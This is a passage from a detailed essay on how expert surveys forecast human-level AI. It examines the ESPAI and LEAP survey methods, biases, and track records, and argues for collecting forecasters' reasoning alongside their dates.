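A single year also hides changes in the shape of the forecast. Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023, the year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the year for a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2027. Respondents became less inclined to think HLMI would take very long, but they did not bring forward the earliest date at which they thought it a real possibility.

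For a short summary, Adamczewski suggests giving two points on the curve instead of the middle one. In his wording, experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This conveys the uncertainty but not the disagreement, and it is about as easy to print as a single year.

### The condition attached to LEAP's 2050

LEAP's headline year of 2050 was produced differently and needs a different correction. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It also asked which year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050.

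So 2050 is the middle of the forecast only within the futures where the panel comes to agree before 2100. To include the other futures, one multiplies:

80% × 50% = 40%

On these figures, the chance by 2050 is about 40%. The same multiplication lowers the published 25% by 2039 to 20%, and the published 75% by 2065 to 60%.

The unconditional median year is the one where the product reaches 50%. For that, the conditional curve has to reach 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%. It stands at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two gives 2057 or 2058. Someone who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not is about seven years too early. (The dates for HLMI have a condition of their own, that science carries on without a major disruption, but nobody asked the respondents how likely that was, so there is no way to remove it.)

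These corrected figures are only approximate, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose one expert is certain that the panel will agree before 2100 and puts the chance of agreement by 2050, if so, at 30%. A second expert gives 80% and 50%. A third thinks agreement is unlikely but would come soon if it came at all, and gives 20% and 90%. The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 30%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 30%. To get the right answer, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers before taking the median. The size of the discrepancy depends on whether the people who doubt that AGI will come before 2100 also expect it to come late if it does.

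The event is also a majority opinion among panelists, which could form some years after the technology arrives, or before it does. The institute defines the event this way because people may still be arguing in 2050 about whether AGI has arrived, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' answers.

### Shares of a panel and probabilities

An earlier LEAP question also relied on the panel's future verdict, and it led to a public dispute. The first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. In announcing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw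 a "23% chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that these were not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should write 30, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote probably has a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

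The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the answers could be. Imagine an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and that if it isn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will say so anyway. Her probability that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" is then

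(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 36%

An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress could be right to answer 37% to the question about percentages. Say the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores these forecasts by squared error, according to titotal, and under that rule her best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel (titotal gets 35%). If the rule were absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely outcome, 13 people.

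Few respondents would have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios alone filled most of three and a half pages, and the question did not appear again at the end. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. As titotal notes, the report wrongly presented a share of votes as a probability, so some respondents surely confused the two as well.

The institute has a reasonable defense. Nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" in 2030 unless someone decides whether progress was rapid, and the panel does this by vote. Without that vote, the organisers could not identify or reward accurate forecasters. Ezra Karger of the institute adds that the format separates a respondent's own view from that of the expert panel. A panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what his colleagues will conclude. In the comments on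 Bouchard's post, one of the report's authors also defends reading the shares as probabilities, citing research on forecasts that are settled by a group's later judgement.

That reading holds in one special case. If everyone on the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would report it falsely, the share choosing "rapid" will be either 100% or 0%, so the expected share equals the probability of rapid progress. The less respondents trust the panel to do this, the less the number reflects their own beliefs. For unlikely scenarios it will usually be too high, because a few panelists will choose "rapid" even in a slow decade.

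By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both its report and its announcement. The announcement now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how each respondent understood it. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands, but points out that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general and that the announcement had cited this question twice.

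Bouchard also complained that respondents who expected much less than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose. In that scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, the 28% for slow progress includes both people who expected AI to stall and people who expected steady gains.

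To fix this, titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for the probability that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid". The first answer would show what each expert believes, and the organisers could score the second. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI resembles the second, since it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but it still combines what experts expect of AI with what they expect of one another.

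## Are the people who answer good at predicting dates?

A poll with a clear question and a sensible way of averaging answers can still give a poor date, because the wrong people replied or because nobody can foresee such things. ESPAI invites every researcher its organisers can reach who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the 2024 round.

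### Who replies

A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, but at 15% there is a lot of room for a difference. Suppose 60% of those who reply expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050, and only 40% of those who ignore the invitation do. The true figure for all the researchers is then

(15% × 60%) + (85% × 40%) = 43%

The poll would report 60%, and nothing in the answers would reveal the error.

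Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the 2023 round might be biased towards alarm. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post presenting the survey results, raised a similar objection. The reader suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks had never opened the questionnaire.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace addresses whether people worried about AI were more likely to answer the survey. The team wrote individually to about 20,000 people, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. Some 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first came up on the third. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on finding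 that the survey dealt with catastrophe. The team also looked up details of many people who had not replied and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad as the whole sample did, 5%.

This is a good defense against the charge of alarmism, but a weaker one for the date estimates. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it gave the topic as the future of AI progress, which is what the date questions are about. A researcher who thinks HLMI is centuries away, or that trying to date it is silly, has less reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. The check on people who had barely thought about social impacts also concerns their estimates of risk, not their dates.

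Skipped questions are a smaller problem. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. The most skipped question, which 10% left blank, asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. Even if everyone who skipped it would have given a very late date, the true median would only move from the 50th percentile of the recorded answers to the 56th.

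The differences in response rates that Grace found between groups are also too small to matter much. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they are about a tenth of the researchers, so their share of the sample falls from 10% to a little under 7%. If their average probability of HLMI by some year differed from men's by ten percentage points, their lower response rate would shift the overall average by about a third of a percentage point.

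People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expect HLMI sooner. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would be about 34% of the sample. If their probability of HLMI by 2047 were also 20 points higher than everyone else's, the published probability for that year would be a bit more than one point too low. Correcting this would make the headline date perhaps a year earlier.

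These corrections cover only characteristics the organisers could look up, so they can't show whether men who expect HLMI soon are keener to answer than other men of the same age and education.

A smaller and better-paid sample might help. The organisers have mentioned spending about $100,000 on payments. The same money would pay 1,000 people $100 each, enough for a 33% response rate if the team invited 3,000 researchers chosen at random. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error on a percentage is about three points, far less than the 17 points of bias in the example above. But doubling the payment might not double the response rate, and ESPAI's rate is already fairly good for a survey of its kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis that predicts a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, and a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025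 got 4%.

Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round, received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The removed replies were 23% of the total. If people invited by mistake were less likely than others to reply, they made up more than 23% of the mailing, and the response rate among the intended researchers was somewhat above 10%.

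The organisers of the same round think it probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which ESPAI draws its names. Sending more reminders would not fix this. Staff at these companies see new models before anyone else does. They may also expect HLMI sooner, since heads of the leading companies forecast much faster progress than LEAP's median expert. Including more of them would then make the survey's date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate, because people who work at an AI company have their own reasons to believe in its product.

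The team published these answers about 21 months after collecting them, so 2042 was 18 years away when respondents chose it and 16 years away at publication. The ESPAI date moved five years closer in the 14 months between October 2023 and December 2024. If opinion had kept moving at that pace, a poll in September 2026 would have given a date around 2035. There is no particular reason to think that it did, but the estimate gives an idea of how much the delay could matter.

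### A date thought up on the spot

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 7.6% of the 2,778 respondents (about 210 people) said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. 10.3% said the social impacts of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

Most of the others presumably worked out their year while filling in the questionnaire. A researcher who builds image-recognition systems knows how quickly those systems have improved. To answer the question about HLMI, she has a minute or two to turn that knowledge into a date that covers every task people do, including surgery and wiring a house. She will probably rely on a round number, a date she has heard from colleagues, or a general impression of how fast AI is progressing. An answer reached this way would also change easily with the wording of the question.

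The change between 2022 and 2023 suggests that general impressions have a good deal of influence on the dates people give. In both years, Grace and colleagues asked for dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. These dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. If respondents based their HLMI dates on their views of particular tasks, we would not expect the HLMI date to move so much when the task dates moved so little.

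Part of this mismatch is arithmetic, because a given change in the speed of progress moves a distant date further than a near one. If a task was ten years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was eight years away in 2023, so the wait shrank by a fifth. The wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third, from 38 years to 24. The gap is therefore smaller in proportion than in years, but it doesn't disappear.

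Quick guesses can still be informative on average if people err in different directions. But AI researchers read the same news and talk to one another, and the 2023 survey took place less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. If the launch made nearly everyone a little too excited, or if nearly everyone had been too complacent before it, averaging their answers would not remove the error.

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". In the FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, but argues that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is relying on some guess about the date anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a decent reason to run the survey and to take it seriously when it suggests that HLMI may come within a few decades, but not much reason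 to prefer 2042 to 2035 or 2055.

### Ninety-five old predictions

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

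Over a third of these predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, the most common range. The pattern was about the same for experts, non-experts, and predictions that had already failed, so a reader in 2012 had no obvious way to tell the latest expert dates from the ones that had turned out wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected a result like this, based on research by the psychologist James Shanteau into which kinds of task experts do well. Experts tend to be good at problems that recur, that can be split into parts, and where they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every morning. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive faces a problem that occurs only once, and may retire or die before the answer is known.

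Unlike ESPAI, the study uses a collection of published predictions, which will contain too many near dates because a person who expects AI in two hundred years has little reason to publish that prediction. Experts' and non-experts' predictions may also be similar only because non-experts repeat what experts say, which would make expertise look useless even if the experts knew something.

Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates for AI with the predictors' life expectancies and found little sign of the Maes–Garreau law, the more cynical theory that forecasters tend to place a technology they long for near the end of their own expected lifetime. The law is named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

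Survey data don't support the theory either. If researchers always dated HLMI to their own old age, and the typical respondent was about as old in each round, the wait would stay the same, but it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The theory also predicts that older researchers will give shorter waits than younger ones. ESPAI doesn't ask for age, so years in the field have to stand in for it. In the 2022 data, these were almost unrelated to respondents' dates, and more experienced researchers gave slightly later dates, not the earlier ones the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues included age in their analysis of the 2019 survey, and it was not a significant predictor.

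The tendency to say "about twenty years" is harder to dismiss. ESPAI's wait of 18 years and LEAP's of 24 both fall within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found the old predictions clustered. But ESPAI's wait fell from 45 years to 18, which a fixed habit would not produce. If the predicted date moves later by about a year every year over the next few rounds, it will start to look like the old pattern.

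### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can yet say whether 2042 is right, but ESPAI has also asked about narrower achievements since 2016, and the dates for some of these have passed or been overtaken by events. The table gives five of them, chosen to include misses in both directions. The dates are those by which the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

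| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Not by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | about 2022 | In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but did not reach the very top |
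| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on an American advanced-placement history exam, which includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper for its DeepSeekMath-V2, against 90 for the best human |

The poker forecast was about right, and the essay forecast was roughly three years late. The Putnam forecast was a quarter of a century too late, though by 2023 respondents had moved it to the mid-2030s at the latest. The laundry forecast was too early. In 2023, Grace and colleagues still listed laundry among the tasks that would require substantial progress in robotics.

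It can be hard to judge whether AI could have done a task by a given date, as with StarCraft. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory with ample funds could get AI to do it within twelve months, whether or not it tried. AlphaStar fell short of the very best players in 2019, and whether a determined attempt in 2021 would have beaten them is a matter of opinion.

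Five hand-picked tasks can't show how large the typical error is, but they do show that errors can go in either direction. This matters for HLMI because it requires machines to be better than humans at every task, so the slowest task determines the date. An error of 25 years about competition mathematics doesn't change that date if mathematics was never going to come last. Errors about robots that do household chores or wiring could matter a great deal, and the 2016 respondents may have been too optimistic about those tasks.

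By the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers had moved their forecasts later for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, which might suggest that they had been too optimistic in general. But they had moved their forecasts for HLMI earlier.

But some of this postponement was unavoidable. Respondents estimate how many years from now a task will be feasible, so they can't give a date in the past. In 2016, they expected AI to beat the best human Angry Birds players by about 2019. A respondent in 2022 could only answer 2022 or later, whether or not AI had done so by then. The organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list, including any they thought AI had already mastered. A forecast that came true on time, or even early, could therefore appear to have moved later. Anyone using these 15 revisions as evidence of excessive optimism would first have to exclude the tasks that AI could already do.

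A fair test of calibration would take all the tasks that researchers gave a 50% chance of being feasible by a certain year and check whether about half were feasible by then. Even with 39 tasks, this would be much less informative than 39 independent tests, because progress on one task tends to go with progress on others. If AI advances faster than people expect, most of the dates will be too late.

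### Forecasting a single year

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later compared the forecasts of 421 participants with the results. Half the questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems.

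| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; the human baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

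This is a good record, considering how much changed in a year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, even though the score rose twentyfold. Some participants had an easier task than the starting scores suggest, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already reached 24% on this benchmark. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47.

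They did less well on events outside the benchmarks. OpenAI had its own scale for how dangerous its models were, and forecasters gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would go up during 2025, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average squared error of these forecasts, where lower is better, is

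(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. With only three events, the worse score may well be bad luck.

The error in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was harder to attribute to luck. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Participants had seen an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual share was about 0.6%.

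These participants differed from ESPAI's. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than AI researchers in general expect it.

To check whether people with short timelines understand the field better, Epoch AI compared participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

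### How the LEAP panel is doing

LEAP's experts have more standing in the field than the AI Digest's participants, and they seem to have been too cautious on one recent question. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure maintained by the research organisation METR. It is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system completes with an 80% success rate. The best system at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

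The survey opened on April 20. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. So 84% of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months appeared within eighteen days. The question is about the best result by the end of December, and a best result can't go down. The median forecast can therefore be too high by at most 18 minutes, but too low by any amount.

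The eighteen days are limited evidence, because companies release new models at irregular intervals, and a large jump just after a survey opens may precede a quiet few months. But the institute reached a similar conclusion after its earlier survey on the future of AI research, writing that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The experts' answer to a second question is more puzzling, because it implies that progress will slow sharply after 2026. They gave a 50% chance that an AI system would reach an eight-hour horizon, again at 80% success, by 2030. Their forecast for 2026 had the horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, doubling about every seven months. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean doubling only every two and a half to three years.

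The median answers to two questions may not match any one expert's views, so some of this could come from combining answers. Still, the typical panelist seems to have expected the trend to slow to about a quarter of its speed. There may be good reasons for this, such as limits on money or computing power. Superforecasters expected a much milder slowdown and gave 2028.

### From next year to 2042

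Accuracy over a year is some evidence that a forecaster follows the field and can judge how long a trend will continue. If someone expected FrontierMath scores to stay below 10% in 2025, their view that AI will need another fifty years deserves less weight, at least if they reached it by the same reasoning.

But forecasters who agree about benchmarks can disagree about nearly everything that comes later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median year for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with Erdil's view can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of whether a machine can do a whole job. Two such forecasters could score equally well on their predictions for 2025 and 2026 while remaining decades apart about HLMI. This is probably why people with short and long timelines did about equally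 well in the AI Digest survey.

Respondents who underestimate near-term progress may also give distant dates that are too late. Changes in ESPAI's date for HLMI give this some support, because it has moved earlier in every round, by one year, then 13, then five. A forecaster who takes account of everything she knows should not be able to predict which way she will revise her forecast. If anything, her median year should drift slightly later until HLMI arrives, because each year that passes without it rules out some of the earliest possibilities.

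Three moves in the same direction are not many, and different people answered each time. LEAP can avoid the second problem because the same panel is surveyed repeatedly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked twice how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. These changes are small but go in the same direction as ESPAI's.

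A reader who thinks experts are slow to react might therefore take a few years off the published date, but it is hard to say how many. The errors in the AI Digest survey were largest for revenue and hacking, and neither can be converted into a number of years until machines can do everything. If the hardest remaining tasks are physical, faster progress in software may hardly affect the date.

The arrival of HLMI would not be enough to show whether a forecaster's probabilities were good. If it came in 2035, someone who had given it a 30% chance by then would not have been wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Judging her probabilities would require many of her forecasts over similar time spans, with known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The oldest ESPAI answers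 are only ten years old, so it will be some time before anyone has a record of how AI researchers' forecasts over twenty or thirty years turned out.

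## Why might the reasons be worth more than the year?

Nobody will know for decades whether today's twenty-year forecasts were any good, so a reader who wants to judge one now has to look at how the forecaster arrived at it. A poll that collects only years gives her nothing to look at. The case for collecting reasons as well has four premises:

1. A forecaster's year follows from assumptions about AI and the world.
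2. Different assumptions can lead to the same year.
3. New evidence bears on the assumptions, and on the year only through them.
4. People who act on a forecast often need to know the assumptions.

If these are true, a record of the year alone leaves out most of what its users need.

Dan Schwarz and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than the final number. They work on FutureSearch, a system that produces forecasts with reasons attached, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their examples are good. In March 2024 the forecasting company Good Judgment published the views of 50 superforecasters on the origins of Covid-19. It listed the kinds of evidence they had used, which were base rates (how often similar things happened in the past), scientific evidence, geopolitical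 context and the views of intelligence agencies, but not the evidence itself. Ten of the fifty dissented, and a virologist who reads the results can't tell whether a new finding about bats should change the minds of the majority, the dissenters or neither group.

### Where a year comes from

Some forecasters can show exactly how they got their number. Schwarz and colleagues admire an estimate by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who gave a 30% chance that AI will go through a large and lasting jump in progress, at a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it does. His chance of a jump within ten years is then

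30% × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 5.5%

A reader who thinks 2% a year is too low can put in 4% and get about 10%. This is a model in Schwarz and colleagues' sense, because a reader can replace its facts or adjust its numbers and the conclusion changes accordingly.

Most people who answer polls probably don't have worked-out reasons for the year they give, since only 7.6% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the question. If a researcher's year is a hunch, asking for her reasons may prompt her to invent some. Refuting those reasons would then give her no cause to change the year, because she didn't base it on them.

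The objection shows that the first premise is not true of everyone, but asking is still useful. Even the answer "I don't really know, it just feels about right" helps readers decide how seriously to take a date. Without reasons, readers have to guess how respondents reached their answers. A contributor to the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* wonders why ESPAI respondents gave so much later dates for occupations than for tasks. Perhaps they weren't thinking very carefully, or perhaps they expected people to go on preferring human priests and artists, although the questionnaire told them to leave out such jobs. A one-sentence explanation from each respondent might have settled the question.

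A probability also doesn't show how much the person who gave it knows. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for a mysterious process whose two outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Alexander sees nothing wrong with this, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask. This is a good defense of probabilities in conversation, but readers of a published poll can't ask, because they don't know who gave which answer.

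### Two forecasters, one date

In this invented example, two forecasters estimate how long it will be before an AI system can do a month of software work by itself. Both give a median of 23 months.

Forecaster A extrapolates the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The best system can manage tasks of 3 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and A thinks the horizon doubles every four months. To get from 3 hours to 167 takes

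log₂(167 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.8 doublings

which, at four months each, comes to about 23 months.

Forecaster B pays no attention to this trend. He thinks that today's systems lack something essential, the ability to learn on the job, and that somebody has to discover how to provide it. He gives the discovery a constant 3% chance in each month that it hasn't yet happened. The chance that it has happened within t months is

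1 − 0.97^t

which passes 50% in month 23.

Their other dates are quite different. Suppose A gives a 10% chance that the doubling time is two months or less and a 10% chance that it is eight months or more.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trend) | month 12 | month 23 | month 46 |
| B (discovery) | month 4 | month 23 | month 76 |

B thinks the system could arrive almost immediately, but he would also be less surprised than A if it took five years.

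ESPAI asks for three points on the curve instead of one, which is enough to separate A from B. It would not separate B from a third forecaster, C, who thinks that today's methods are good enough and only money is missing. C sees a 3% chance each month that some company will commit the necessary sum, and expects success almost at once if it does. His curve is the same as B's at every point, so asking for more points would not help. Yet a breakthrough in machine learning would greatly change B's forecast and barely change C's, while a giant investment would have the opposite effect.

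### After a year of evidence

Twelve months later, new measurements show that the horizon has been doubling every eight months, not every four. It has doubled one and a half times, from 3 hours to about 8.5, so 4.3 doublings remain. The table below shows the forecasters' median waits now if the discovery hasn't happened. The middle row shows what they would have been if the old trend had continued.

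| | A's median wait | B's median wait |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 23 months | 23 months |
| After a year of doubling every four months | 11 months | 23 months |
| After a year of doubling every eight months | 34 months | 23 months |

B still expects to wait 23 months because his monthly chance is constant. He also has little reason to revise the 3%, because on his assumptions there was a 69% chance that the first year would pass without a discovery.

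Someone who had kept only the two original answers could not use the new measurements to update them. She would know that both forecasters had said 23 months, but not that one forecaster's own reasoning now implied a very different date. If she had also kept their reasons, she could work out both new dates in a few minutes.

She could also ask them again, as LEAP does with its panel. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues for recording numerical forecasts and tracking them, so that people can later see how beliefs about risks have changed. In the example, a second poll would find A at 34 months and B at 23. The drawback is the delay, which was 21 months for ESPAI's 2024 round. It would also be hard to tell whether A had changed her forecast because of the measurements or because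 of a gloomy article she had just read.

Schwarz and colleagues think that facts and models stay useful longer than forecasts alone. They say that Epoch AI's work on training data, computing performance and algorithms becomes more useful over time, while the AGI forecasts Good Judgment published in 2022 already seemed out of date to them in 2024.

A more awkward objection is that forecasters don't always change their minds for the reasons one would expect. Ajeya Cotra wrote a long report estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. She later moved her dates earlier. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that the changes came largely from thinking more and talking to people, "rather than updates from events in the world". Someone who applied her old assumptions to the latest news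 would not have predicted her new date.

That isn't quite a failure of the report, though, because Cotra had published her assumptions. Readers could see which ones she had changed and decide whether they agreed. According to the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a mistake about one parameter can ruin a whole project of this kind. A hunch can be just as wrong, but it has no parameter that someone could find and correct.

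### Many answers, one source

Agreement among a thousand forecasters is strong evidence if each worked out the answer separately, but if they all took the date from one analyst, their answers count as only one forecast.

Most cases will lie somewhere in between. As another invented example, suppose that a thousand respondents each make an error with two parts. One part is her own, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 20 years. The other has a typical size of 10 years, and it is the same for everybody because they all rely on the same influential report. Averaging a thousand answers shrinks the individual part to

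20 ÷ √1000 ≈ 0.6 years

but leaves the shared part at 10. The average will therefore typically miss by about ten years. Five people whose errors were just as large but entirely separate would do equally well.

The answers alone could not reveal a shared error, because it moves them all in the same direction and leaves the distances between them unchanged. An analyst who calculated a margin of error from the spread of answers would report about 1.2 years either way. Even if hundreds of people gave the same year, she couldn't be sure they had copied it, because people also like round numbers. She would have to ask them where they got it.

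Some people do get their dates from others. In October 2022, 91 readers of two online forums with an interest in AI risk said whose views on timelines they relied on. The most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anybody else. These were volunteers from a small community, so the result is weak evidence about the researchers who answer ESPAI. But it may understate how much this community relied on a few people, since some of those named less often probably relied on Cotra too.

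*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say whose forecast they are using. In one of its examples, the speaker has put her own numbers into Cotra's framework, after half an hour's thought, and got a median of 2030. In another, the speaker uses Cotra's dates because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. A poll that asked only for the year would record these as two separate opinions, although both rely on Cotra's work.

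A reader can do more with a forecast when its author explains it, as Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* shows. Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His dates could be too late if AI speeds up its own development, or too early if a shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, slows progress more than he thinks. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he can't fully follow the argument that scarce computing power wouldn't hold back better algorithms.

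A poll of Alexander, Lifland and Kokotajlo would collect three forecast years. A reader who also knows their reasons can see that Alexander's year is not much of an independent check on Lifland's, and that if Lifland has made a mistake, Alexander has probably inherited it.

Relying on someone who knows more will often give a busy person a better date than she would have worked out herself, but it is a mistake to count her date as additional evidence. A few forecasters try to prevent this when they give their own forecasts. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one says he usually reports probabilities close to what he would think without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades".

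### What someone needs in order to decide

Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a forecast is most useful when somebody commissions it for a particular decision. He imagines someone thinking of founding a company. She would want to know how often startups succeed, how often her friends' startups have succeeded, and how likely each step of her own plan is to work. From these she could estimate what she would earn and compare that with staying in her job.

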